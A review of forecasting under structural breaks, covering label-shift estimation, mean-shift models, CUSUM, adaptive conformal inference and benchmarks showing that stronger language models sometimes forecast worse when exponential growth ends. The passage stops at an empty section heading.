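*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) notes that forecasters commonly don't know the new base rates but can estimate them from new cases whose outcomes are still unknown. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes the standard procedure, which Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002. In the bankruptcy example, the share of firms with the warning sign rises from about 6% to 14% in the recession. The forecaster first applies its old rule to every firm and averages the forecasts, which gives 3.3%. It takes 3.3% as the new base rate, corrects all its forecasts and averages them again, which gives 5.1%. The next round gives 7.2%, and the estimate eventually settles at 20%.

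But the sign would also appear in 14% of firms if the failure rate had stayed at 2% and a new accounting rule had made the sign more common among healthy firms. The procedure can't distinguish these situations, so it would again estimate a failure rate of 20% and give every firm with the sign a 71% chance of failing, when the true chance was 7%. It also needs a good forecaster to start with. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists full calibration and reasonable accuracy among its assumptions.

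*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested credit-risk models on a later period and found an average gap of 7 to 8 percentage points between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Recalibration removed 64 to 93% of that gap, which suggests that most of the problem was a simple shift in the base rate. But the recalibration used outcomes from the later period, so no lender could have applied it in time.

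Forecasters can recalibrate a model on recent outcomes when conditions shift, but those outcomes can mislead. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested three models that predict whether people will click on adverts. Recalibrating on recent data usually helped when a model was miscalibrated, but it sometimes did harm. In one run, all three models gave probabilities that were too low on Sunday and Monday and too high on Wednesday, so a correction based on the weekend would have pushed Wednesday's forecasts the wrong way.

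### A shifted average

For numerical series, the most damaging change is often a shift in the average. The main theory comes from the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, whose *Forecasting with Breaks* separates breaks that come after a forecast from breaks that are already in the data. Missing the first kind is not a model's fault unless there was some warning. Even when the break is already in the data, a common type of model keeps making the same error long afterward.

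Take a series that tends to return to its average. Each period it moves halfway back to a mean of 2, plus a random shock, and the model has learned this rule exactly:

forecast = 2 + 0.5 × (last value − 2)

Then the true mean becomes 6. The table shows the series starting from its old level of 2, without the random shocks, and compares three ways of forecasting it.

| Period after the shift | Outcome | Old-mean model | No-change forecast | Differenced model |
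|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 3.75 | 5.5 | 5.75 |

The old-mean model's forecasts will be too low by 2 in every period until someone re-estimates the mean. After period 1, it forecasts a fall from 4 to 3 because it treats the rise as a temporary deviation, but the series goes up to 5.

This also ruins calibration. If the random shocks have a standard deviation of 1, the model's 90% range, which extends 1.64 on either side of its forecast, now contains only 36% of outcomes. When the series is at 6, the model gives a 16% chance that the next value will exceed 5, but the true chance is 84%.

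A no-change forecast repeats the last value. It misses the first jump by 2 as well, but its error then halves every period, because each new value contains information about the new mean. When the mean is stable, it is less accurate than the old-mean model because it ignores the pull towards the mean. The old-mean model's error variance is then just the variance of the shocks, σ². The distance from the mean has variance σ²/(1 − 0.5²), or 4σ²/3, and the pull is half that distance, so ignoring it adds a quarter of that variance, σ²/3. The no-change forecast's error variance is therefore 4σ²/3, a third more than the old-mean model's.

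*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, describes a remedy from Hendry that keeps part of the model and drops the part that breaks. The differenced model predicts the next change from the last change, so the mean disappears from the formula:

forecast = last value + 0.5 × (last value − the value before it)

After the first miss, the forecast is immediately right again. However, each error includes the previous period's shock as well as the current one, which doubles the error variance when conditions are stable.

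The choice between the no-change forecast and the old-mean model depends on how often breaks occur. With σ = 1, suppose analysts need ten periods to notice a break and re-estimate the old-mean model. Each break then adds 10 × 2², or 40, to that model's total squared error. The no-change forecast adds about 5.3 per break and a third of a unit in every period. The added errors are equal if a break of this size occurs about once in 104 periods. With monthly data, a forecaster should therefore prefer the no-change rule if it expects such breaks more than once every nine years or so. This calculation favours the no-change rule only for shifts in level, and the rule can do badly on growth series that collapse.

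Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, conclude that in an economy subject to breaks, a well-specified model need not forecast better than a badly specified one. Variables that cause the outcome need not predict it better than irrelevant ones. This matters for AI forecasters because developers usually choose systems by how well they did on past questions, which favors the model that best describes the old regime.

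The example also shows the difference between two habits that people often call caution. A language model that pulls every forecast towards a long-run historical base rate behaves like the old-mean model and may stay wrong for years. One that assumes the latest situation will continue behaves like the no-change forecast, so it misses the break but recovers. An instruction to "lean towards the status quo" could produce either, depending on whether the model takes "status quo" to mean conditions over the last month or over the past fifty years.

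### Detecting a break from accumulated errors

A forecaster could avoid the choice between accuracy and robustness by using the better model in calm times and switching when a break occurs. It then has to notice the break. One large error could be chance, but a run of errors in the same direction probably isn't. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

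Here eₜ is the latest error and k is an allowance that keeps the total near zero when errors are random. The forecaster raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. A second total with the signs reversed detects errors in the other direction.

In the shifted-mean example, the average error jumps from 0 to 2, and a sensible allowance is half that jump, k = 1. With h = 2, a standard approximation gives an average delay of just under 3 periods after the break and one false alarm about every 280 periods. With a break this large, raising h to 3 adds only one period of delay and cuts false alarms to one about every 2,100 periods. A break a quarter of the size takes about 22 periods on average to detect if the forecaster again accepts one false alarm every 280 periods, which is nearly two years with monthly data.

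Yes-or-no forecasts need a different total, because even a calibrated forecast of 2% is sometimes followed by a Yes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) compares how likely the observed answers are under two assumptions, that the forecasts are still calibrated and that the true odds have shifted. It uses separate charts to detect when Yes answers become more or less frequent than forecast and when forecasts become too extreme or not extreme enough.

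Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of a series of independent questions, and raises an alarm once the answers are about 20 times as likely under a higher rate as under 2%. If the true rate has risen to 20%, this takes about 10 questions. If it has risen to 4%, it takes nearly 400. So if wars or financial crises became twice as frequent, which would be very important to know, this kind of monitoring might not detect the change for decades.

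Forecasters usually respond to an alarm by discarding the old data. In *Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration*, Li (2026) tested this approach when the date of the change is known in advance, so there is no detection delay. One method restarted at that date, building each 90% range only from later errors. Five others ignored the date and adjusted gradually. After a large simulated shift, five times the standard deviation of the noise, the restarted method's coverage was on average 3.5 percentage points away from 90% at the 50th forecast, compared with 5.2 to 8.1 points for the gradual methods. When the date brought no actual change, the restarted method was 3.6 points off because it had discarded useful data, while one of the gradual methods was 1.7 points off.

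Li also tested the restart on real dates, resetting the ranges for US Treasury yields at each of 38 interest rate decisions by the central bank. Ten days after a decision, the restarted ranges' coverage was 12.8 points off on average, compared with 6.8 to 8.8 for the gradual methods. Most decisions evidently changed too little to justify a restart, so treating each one as a new regime made the forecasts worse.

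### Adaptive conformal inference

A forecaster can also widen its ranges after misses without deciding whether a break has occurred. Conformal prediction builds a range from past errors. For a 90% range, it finds the size that 90% of recent errors stayed within and extends the range that far on either side of the forecast. If future errors resemble past ones, about 90% of outcomes will fall inside. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added feedback for the case where they don't. Their method keeps a working miss rate αₜ, which starts at the target α = 0.1, and sizes each range so that a share αₜ of recent errors would have missed it. After each outcome it updates:

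αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). The step size γ controls how fast αₜ adjusts, and Gibbs and Candès used 0.005. A miss then lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits cancel one miss, which matches the 90% target. A larger step reacts faster but makes the ranges swing between too narrow and too wide.

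The method has a striking guarantee. After T forecasts, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds for any data, including data with breaks. With the settings above, the bound is 181/T. It guarantees nothing for the first 181 forecasts, because it is at least 1 and two shares can never differ by more than that. The bound falls to 5 percentage points after 3,620 forecasts, or about 14 years of daily stock market forecasts.

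The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. If αₜ falls below zero, the method gives an infinitely wide range, which cannot miss, and the proof relies on this. A useless method that gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would also meet a 90% coverage target. Gibbs and Candès proved a result about shorter periods, but their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), acknowledges that the result needed three assumptions, including that the size of the shift is known, and that none of them is realistic.

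In tests the method does much better than its worst case. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks and showed results for four where ranges without feedback had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With feedback, coverage averaged over two-year windows stayed within the variation that chance alone would produce. But two-year averages can hide a few bad weeks, which may be the ones that matter. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar difference in simulated data with an abrupt shift, where coverage of the standard 90% ranges fell to about 84% while adaptive conformal inference stayed close to 90%.

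Li's results show why a good average can mislead. If a forecaster's ranges contain 98% of outcomes for six months and 82% for the next six, the year's average meets a 90% target, even though the ranges were too wide in the first half and too narrow in the second. In Li's simulations, adaptive conformal inference quickly brought average coverage to its target, but even after 5,000 forecasts the coverage of the next range was still typically 7.8 percentage points off, because the method's fixed step size keeps changing it.

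The hardest real case in Li's study was Australia's electricity market, which switched to five-minute settlement on October 1, 2021. A 90% range fixed before the switch contained only 51.5% of outcomes over the next 400 days. On the 50th day, the best method tested gave a range that would have contained only about 45% of later outcomes. Even ranges built only from errors after the switch failed, which suggests that prices kept changing after the official date and that an announced reform may mark only the start of a regime change.

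Wider ranges also don't correct the central forecast. In the shifted-mean example, the old-mean model could regain 90% coverage by extending its range to 3.3 units on either side, twice the original width, but the range would still be centred 2 units too low.

### News after the knowledge cutoff

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) measured how much language models gain from searching for recent news. It used 150 questions from betting markets in September 2026, excluding those whose market odds implied a nearly certain outcome. Every two days while the questions were open, it saved the results from four search services, so that models tested later could read what they could have found at the time with no risk of seeing the answer.

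On uncertain questions about the next two weeks, all the models had Brier scores between 0.258 and 0.300 without search results, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With search results, their scores improved to between 0.208 and 0.244, while the market scored 0.176. Nearly all the models' skill on these questions therefore came from fresh information rather than from what they had learned in training.

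When a model did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading. For one album, every search service returned first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies. The market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%, and the album sold 61,000. The relevant numbers were in sales tracking data, not in articles. Models also misread information they had found. All of them read that the Panama Canal's limits allowed at most 226 transits in a week, but three still put the chance of more than 225 at 43–60%, compared with the market's 6%.

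*Hindcast* (2026) found that searching an archive improved the Brier scores of eight out of nine models. Accuracy rose by a median of 14 percentage points on questions the archive covered well, but barely changed on questions it didn't cover. This limits how much searching can help under regime change. People write a great deal about a new law, but a gradual change in how firms use software may go unreported until official statistics appear.

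Forecasters also have to revise their earlier views when they find relevant news. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 day by day while AI agents updated their answers to 330 questions. The questions were open-ended, such as who would win an election, and the agents had to propose the possible answers themselves. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT 5.5, ended with 24.8% of its top answers correct. Without the daily news updates, it got 17.9% right. When asked about each question afresh, one day before the answer came out, the same model got 31.2% right. It had access to the same articles as in the replay with daily news, so following the story from the start had made it less accurate. This may be partly because it had to divide its attention among hundreds of questions in the replay.

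A further experiment suggests that models anchor on the forecasts they start from. Goel and colleagues started five models from the forecasts of the weakest one, which were worse than making no forecast. The models saw questions resolve and received negative scores, but none had reached zero by the end of the three months, although some had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts. The models also tended to treat their earlier notes as established fact.

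Tao and colleagues saw a case of this in September. Before an interest rate decision by Norway's central bank, all four models kept lowering the probability of a rise because their notes focused on softer inflation. The market moved the other way, and the bank raised rates. But removing the notes made one model's forecasts erratic and slightly worsened its scores. Memory creates the same trade-off between steadiness and speed as γ does in adaptive conformal inference. Neither experiment contained an obvious regime change, and OpenAI has released newer models since GPT 5.5, so it is still unclear how well current systems revise their forecasts after a large break.

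### Adaptation within the prompt

A model such as Chronos-2 can infer the pattern of a new series from its input, which researchers call in-context learning. This works well when all the examples come from one process, but after a structural break the input mixes data from two processes, and the older data can distort the forecast.

In a controlled experiment, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026, *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*) trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on sequences of 30 input-output pairs. One linear rule generated the early pairs and a different rule generated the later ones. The switch came anywhere from the 10th to the 20th pair in training and at the 12th in the test. Some models received no information about the timing of the switch, some received it in advance, and others received it just after the switch.

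Every model's error jumped when the rule changed. Models that weren't given the date of the change kept applying the old rule, and their errors were almost ten times as large as those of a model with no information about either rule. The model given the date in advance dropped the old rule on time, but it had no examples of the new one, so it did only as well as the model with no information. Models given the date afterwards caught up after one step, while those never given it needed several more examples.

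The uninformed models behaved almost exactly like the best possible statistical method, which makes a forecast for every possible date of the break and weights each forecast by how well its date fits the data so far. Hedging against a break made the models less accurate before it came. They had learned to hedge in training, where every sequence contained a break. A model trained on few breaks might not have learned this, and it is hard to know how many types of break a large commercial model has learned from.

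In one variant, the new rule was roughly the reverse of the old one. The transformers learned to keep using the old data but reverse what it implied, which gave them a useful forecast sooner. Old data can therefore help in a new regime if the forecaster knows how the new regime relates to the old one.

Dudley and colleagues then tested an existing forecasting model on real disease records from Thailand between 1980 and 2021. They gave the model other episodes in which a policy had changed the course of a disease, and always specified whether the policy should push cases up or down. Adding the date of the change cut the model's error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change, but the advantage faded as new data came in. Adding the dates of central bank announcements also reduced errors in forecasts of US interest rates and share prices. These gains depend on someone knowing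 when the change will happen, which is realistic for a scheduled policy but much less so for a leap in AI capabilities.

Another approach is to look for past periods that resemble the present. In *History Rhymes*, Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025) trained a system on the US stock market from 2007 to 2023. For each day, it retrieves the five earlier days with the most similar news, inflation, unemployment, growth and interest rates, and uses them to predict whether prices will rise. On Apple and Exxon shares in 2024, it was the only one of five variants whose simulated trades made money. The variant that used only market numbers had earned the best risk-adjusted returns on the earlier data but then lost money on Apple, much as Clements and Hendry's theory predicts. Two stocks in one year are weak evidence, though, and the method depends on the historical data containing a similar period.

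### Combining language models with statistical models

Statistical models are precise while a pattern lasts, and language models can read about its end, so combining them is an obvious idea. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested it on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a set of statistical models. If g is the existing forecast and f is the language model's, the simplest combination is

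h = g + λ(f − g)

The weight λ determines how far to move the existing forecast towards the language model's. It should be positive if the existing forecast was usually too low when the language model's was higher, and zero if past disagreements between the two were unrelated to the existing forecast's errors.

A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's predictions. The best single language model had a Brier score of 0.0946, a quarter worse than the existing forecasts, which scored 0.0757 after calibration. Combining four language models with those forecasts improved the score by 3.35%, to 0.0732. On 520 questions where the existing forecast came from statistical models, the score improved from 0.1737 to 0.1691. The language models had no access to search, so this probably understates what a full system could add. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the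 gain was similar in size but not statistically significant.

Tiwari and colleagues learn the weights from questions that have already resolved. Their system leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150 resolved questions. Once a source has 50, the system gives equal weight to evidence from that source and evidence from all sources. This is sensible when conditions are stable, but under regime change, the weights describe how useful the language model was before the break. Suppose λ, the weight on the language model, is 0.2, which is about the average they found for the markets and crowds with the fewest participants. A statistical model gives a 5% chance of a rise in unemployment, and a language model supplied with reports of a wave of automation gives 60%. The combined forecast is 16%. If the language model is right, the combination has discarded most of the information it provided.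 Raising λ to 0.8 would give 49%, but nobody could justify that weight from the record.

### The wait for outcomes

A forecaster can learn that conditions have changed before any outcomes arrive, but has little basis for estimating by how much. Dudley and colleagues' best-informed model was given the exact date of the break, but its forecasts still depended on a guess about the new rule. Li's restarted method gives an infinitely wide range until it has two errors from the new regime, which avoids false precision but doesn't help anyone who has to act. Estimating a new base rate from unresolved cases is a partial exception, but it assumes that the evidence still relates to outcomes as it did before, and only outcomes can test that assumption.

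The first few outcomes after a break are also too few to recalibrate accurately. Li proves that even if a method knows the date of the break, its worst-case error in coverage shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of outcomes, so halving the error takes at least four times as many. In the simulations, the coverage of a 90% range is still off by about 3.5 percentage points on average after fifty outcomes. Collecting fifty outcomes takes less than an hour in a market that settles every minute, about four years with monthly employment figures, and half a century with annual economic growth figures.

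Long-range forecasts take even longer to correct, because each one resolves only at the end of its horizon. A system that misjudges how AI will affect wages in ten years gets its first direct correction after ten years. It can watch earlier signs, such as job advertisements or company spending on software, but it learned under the old regime what those signs mean for wages. For unprecedented events, the system has no example to learn from until one happens.

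## When fast growth stops and stronger models forecast worse

Before a trend breaks, the data contain only the trend. A forecaster that picks it up quickly does well while it lasts, but may then make a larger error after the break than a weaker forecaster would. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested 29 language models on quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them. The more capable models forecast better at short range and worse at long range.

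Inverse scaling means that more capable models do worse on a task. *Inverse Scaling*, a 2023 paper by McKenzie and colleagues, reports 11 examples from a public contest. One proposed cause was that models tend to repeat memorised text instead of following new instructions. Merrill and colleagues describe most earlier examples as narrow, adversarial or dependent on the wording of the prompt, and in many of them, performance improved again with even larger models. Inverse scaling would matter more in forecasts of epidemics and house prices, because people act on those forecasts.

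### Forecasting a strategy game

The main test, described in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. Computer players play a game up to turn 60. Software then writes a report of roughly 300 lines, which gives each civilisation's treasury, cities, territory and technologies every five turns and lists the main events. A language model reads the report and forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. The game then continues and produces the actual outcomes, so nobody has to wait months for them and no training data can contain them.

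Numerical questions are paired with yes-or-no questions. One pair is "How many cities will the Komi civilisation have on turn 240?" and "Will it have more than 25?" For the numerical question, the model gives its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. The 90th percentile is the value the model thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. Lee and colleagues also asked questions about turn 60, which can be answered from the report. The nine models they examined most closely made almost no mistakes on these, so misreading the report can't explain the bad forecasts.

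Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks into one number. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 114 to Claude Opus 4.6 at 155. They calculated the rank correlation between capability and forecasting accuracy, which is +1 if a stronger model always forecasts better, −1 if it always forecasts worse, and 0 if there is no relation.

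For numerical forecasts, scored with CRPS, the correlation was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02, 28 models). For yes-or-no questions about the same games, the correlation was +0.45. The question format does not explain the difference, because stronger models again did better when Merrill and colleagues converted the numerical forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts.

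The effect depended on whether a quantity could fall. At the longest horizon, stronger models were worse at forecasting treasuries, territory, population and city counts. Treasuries dropped more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games, and the other three each declined in 35–48%. Stronger models did better on the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and on a civilisation's overall score, which rarely falls for long. But the evidence comes largely from treasuries, the only one of the six quantities with a statistically significant correlation (−0.46). The correlation for cities was only −0.10, and the combined correlation for territory, population and cities was −0.26, which chance could easily produce.

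The models also come from different makers and were trained differently, which could create a false link between capability and forecasting performance. But among OpenAI's ten models alone, the correlation at the two longest horizons was −0.80 for the quantities that can fall. It also stayed negative in all 10,000 random selections that kept only one model from each family of related releases.

### The cost of a high upper estimate

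The extra loss came mainly from the 90th-percentile forecasts. For those forecasts alone, the correlation between capability and accuracy fell from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. Stronger models raised their upper estimates to follow the growth, but their lower estimates were about the same as those of weaker models.

Pinball loss scores a single percentile. For a forecast at probability level q (0.9 for the 90th percentile), it is

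(1 − q) × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is below the forecast

q × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is above it

At the 90th percentile, each unit of overestimate therefore adds 0.1 to the loss, and each unit of underestimate adds 0.9. A weighted sum of these losses over many levels approximates the CRPS, and *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026) calculates it this way from 99 levels.

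Suppose two models forecast next month's cases in a growing epidemic. Both have a median of 200, but one has a 90th percentile of 500 and the other 5,000. A lockdown then stops the growth and the outcome is 100. The quantile loss is 0.1 × 400 = 40 for the lower 90th percentile and 0.1 × 4,900 = 490 for the higher one. A yes-or-no question about whether cases will exceed 200 does not show this difference, because both models give 50% and get a Brier score of 0.25.

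If growth continues and cases reach 5,000, the higher estimate costs nothing and the lower one costs 0.9 × 4,500 = 4,050. Let p be the chance that growth continues, and suppose that 100 and 5,000 are the only possible outcomes. The two estimates have the same expected cost when

40(1 − p) + 4,050p = 490(1 − p)

which gives p = 10%. The higher estimate is better whenever growth has more than a 10% chance of continuing. Raising the upper estimate during rapid growth can therefore be quite reasonable, and a test in which growth always stops will make it look like a mistake.

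### Simulated epidemics and a straight-line control

Freeciv is complicated, so Merrill and colleagues repeated the test on 50 simulated epidemics. The simulation divides a population of N people into those who can still catch the disease (S), those who have it (I) and those who have recovered. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N

where β is the transmission rate. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow by about the same percentage every day. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public health measure cuts β by 30–70%, and cases later fall. The models saw only the first 60 days, as numbers without labels, and forecast up to 210 days further. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 (−0.83 to −0.26).

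For comparison, the models also forecast series that rose in a straight line and then dropped. Stronger models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61 (+0.30 to +0.82), including when the drop was permanent (+0.70). A break alone therefore does not cause inverse scaling.

The likely reason is that a forecaster who extends exponential growth too far makes a much larger error than one who extends linear growth too far. A line that rose by 60 in the first 60 days would rise by another 210 in the next 210 days, while a series that doubles every ten days would grow about two-million-fold in the same time.

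Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that continues. They expected no inverse scaling there and thought the comparison would add little. But the pinball calculation suggests that stronger models should do better on such series, because their higher upper estimates would be closer to the outcomes. If so, the experiments show that stronger models predict more growth, and that this makes their forecasts worse when every epidemic ends. The missing test matters for forecasts about AI, where people have underestimated growth more often than they have overestimated it.

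### Model size and post-training

The Epoch index can't show which part of capability causes the problem, because stronger models tend to be larger and to have had more training of several kinds. Merrill and colleagues therefore compared four versions of Meta's Llama-3.1, a base and an instruct model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The base models were trained only to continue text, while the instruct models were trained further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Each model continued 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series ten times each, and the researchers used the CRPS to compare the spread of these continuations with the outcome.

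The table gives the errors 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme scores at each end.

| Model | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Epidemics, median | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 3,100 | 190 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 1.1 million | 230 | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 67,000 | 680 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 | 5.8 |

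Larger size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse still. No simulated population had more than a million people, so an error of 10¹⁶ means that the model kept forecasting exponential growth. In the smaller model, post-training barely changed the median error but made the error at least ten times as large in 41% of the epidemics. In the larger model, it did so in 63% of them, and the median error grew about 34-fold. Neither size nor post-training made much difference to forecasts of straight lines.

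This experiment changes size and training directly, so it is better evidence of cause than a correlation across companies. But Meta's post-training combines several steps, including training on human feedback and safety training, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The models also forecast by continuing a list of numbers instead of stating percentiles, and most AI forecasters don't work that way.

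### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

Merrill and colleagues then gave the models real data, again as numbers without labels.

| Data | Number of series | Correlation between capability and accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 36 months ahead | 19 US metropolitan areas | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
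| Consumer prices in hyperinflation | 12 episodes | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 seasons in individual states | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |
| Recent US influenza | 50 | +0.14 | includes 0 (p = 0.50) |

They chose the first three kinds of data because their growth was known to have ended. The house price records, for example, ended in December 2005, shortly before the US housing market crashed. These results show that inverse scaling can occur in real data, but not how often forecasters would encounter it.

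The measles data gives a better idea of that, because it covers all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962, mild and severe, before a vaccine was available. At two weeks, stronger models forecast better (a correlation of +0.64). The correlation had disappeared by about eight weeks and was negative from 12 weeks on. This negative correlation is fairly fragile. It was −0.40 at 16 weeks, but removing three Mistral models, which were weak on the Epoch index but good at this task, weakened it to −0.20, which is not statistically significant.

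Merrill and colleagues planned a test of the explanation using influenza. They predicted no inverse scaling because influenza grows less explosively than measles, and they found none. If stronger models simply did badly on disease data, they should have done worse on influenza too. A test on older influenza epidemics gave a correlation of +0.22, but it included only seven models. These results support the explanation but don't settle it, because neither rules out a weak negative correlation.

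### What the models knew

Merrill and colleagues also told the models what the data described, since an epidemic or a housing bubble can't be identified from the numbers alone. Giving the country and start date for COVID-19 changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the subject also removed the inverse scaling for house prices and weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics, but made no difference for hyperinflation. A vaguer warning that the trend might or might not continue helped only with house prices.

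Memory may partly explain the COVID-19 result. A model that knows the country and the date may recall when cases peaked there, and stronger models probably remember more. Such recall would not help with a new epidemic. The measles test avoids much of this problem because the models were told only that the numbers described a communicable disease, not which disease, place or year. Among the models that answered nearly all of these questions, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. That suggests general knowledge of how epidemics end can help, at least with measles.

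The hyperinflation result shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and not use it. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what had been happening in each economy at the time, the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from data for 1985–1989, wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". Its median forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times the eventual outcome. One example can't show how often this happens, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer.

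The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly but did not usefully account for its size. *CivWorldBench* (2026) found a similar weakness in another Freeciv test. Most of its eleven models did better than chance at predicting which way a change to the game would move the result, but they estimated the size of the effect poorly. This matters for forecasts about AI because a system may mention a possible regime change in its written explanation and still give percentiles based on the old trend.

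### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

The same data suggests that models generally expect too little growth, despite their high upper estimates. If their 90th percentiles were correct, 90% of outcomes would fall below them. In Freeciv at the longest horizon, only 61% of outcomes were below the 90th percentile for quantities that can fall. For measles cases at 16 weeks, only 21% were.

Stronger models did better on this measure because their 90th percentiles were higher. They can still have a larger average loss, because this measure counts misses, while the loss depends on their size. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, and one has a 90th percentile of 100 million cases when the outcome is a few hundred. The loss on that forecast is about 10 million, which adds 10,000 to the average loss however good the other 999 are.

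Something like this happened in the measles test. Several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for the three Mistral models. Merrill and colleagues attribute the loss to ordinary seasons, which outnumber severe ones. But only about a fifth of outcomes fell below the forecasts' 90th percentile, so the overshoots that dominated the loss must have been enormous rather than common.

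*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a November paper with the same short title as the June one, examined the models' forecasts of the 75th percentile, which at most 25% of outcomes should exceed. At the longest horizons, 56% of outcomes exceeded it in Freeciv and 82% did for measles. All 28 models tested on measles put it too low. On a smaller set of series that the models forecast both with and without an explicit label, the share of outcomes above the 75th percentile was 86% without the label and 92% with it.

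Part of this comes from how the researchers set up the measles test. They included only outbreaks above a certain size and used the whole season's record to start each forecast before the peak. Growth was therefore more likely than in a random sample, and nothing in the models' input indicated this.

These results complicate the idea that AI forecasters expect fast growth to last too long. More of the measles forecasts predicted too little growth than too much, but the overestimates could be large enough to make the average forecast too high. A planner who relied on the typical forecast would probably prepare for too few cases. Relying on the highest forecasts might occasionally mean preparing for more cases than there are people in the population.

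### Later tests with stronger models

Most of the experiments on epidemics, prices and inflation used the lowest reasoning setting, so the models had little chance to think about whether growth would last. The low setting probably does not explain the inverse scaling. In Freeciv, where models used their normal settings, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56 among the 11 that reasoned by default, though with so few models it was not quite statistically significant. Merrill and colleagues also gave three strong models much more reasoning on 300 measles series, and the overall correlation at long horizons changed by less than 0.03. They have not published a full rerun.

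The November paper covers 24 models, including stronger ones released since the original tests, such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues replayed each Freeciv game 1,000 times from turn 60 and scored the models' forecasts against the whole range of outcomes. This time the stronger models made better numerical forecasts. The correlation between model strength and forecast quality was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon, including 150 turns, where the earlier test had found −0.36. In simulated epidemics it was +0.75.

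The two tests used different questions, which could explain much of the apparent reversal. Of the 300 numerical questions about Freeciv, 240 concerned totals that can only rise, such as technologies known or cities captured. None concerned treasuries, which had shown the clearest inverse scaling. Stronger models had also done better on technologies in the earlier test.

The new epidemic test was also easier because the models received the disease's parameters and forecast total new infections only 20 to 40 days ahead in a population of 5,000. With that information, they could in principle calculate when the disease would run out of people to infect. A standard epidemic calculation from the same information still beat 17 of the 24 models. To find out whether inverse scaling has disappeared, researchers would need to give the newer models the original questions, with the same unlabelled numbers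 and long horizons.

The newer models still forecast Freeciv poorly. A simple rule that took the current value and added the changes seen in other games had an error of 0.070, compared with 0.402 for the best model. The rule used information about how such games usually develop after turn 60, which the models did not have. For AI-driven change, there may be no similar cases from which to build such a rule.

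Nobody has yet made a useful comparison with people on these tasks. In a pilot in the June paper, ten people answered 24 questions about Freeciv, and their combined forecast was about as good as spreading the probability evenly over all the answer ranges. So it is unclear whether human experts would forecast better than the models when rapid growth ends.

Stronger models do not always do better on yes-or-no questions either. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude models on questions from prediction markets. All four had Brier scores of about 0.19, but Opus 4.6 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1. This is only one pair of models, and the result is not evidence about rapid growth.

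### Scoring the tails

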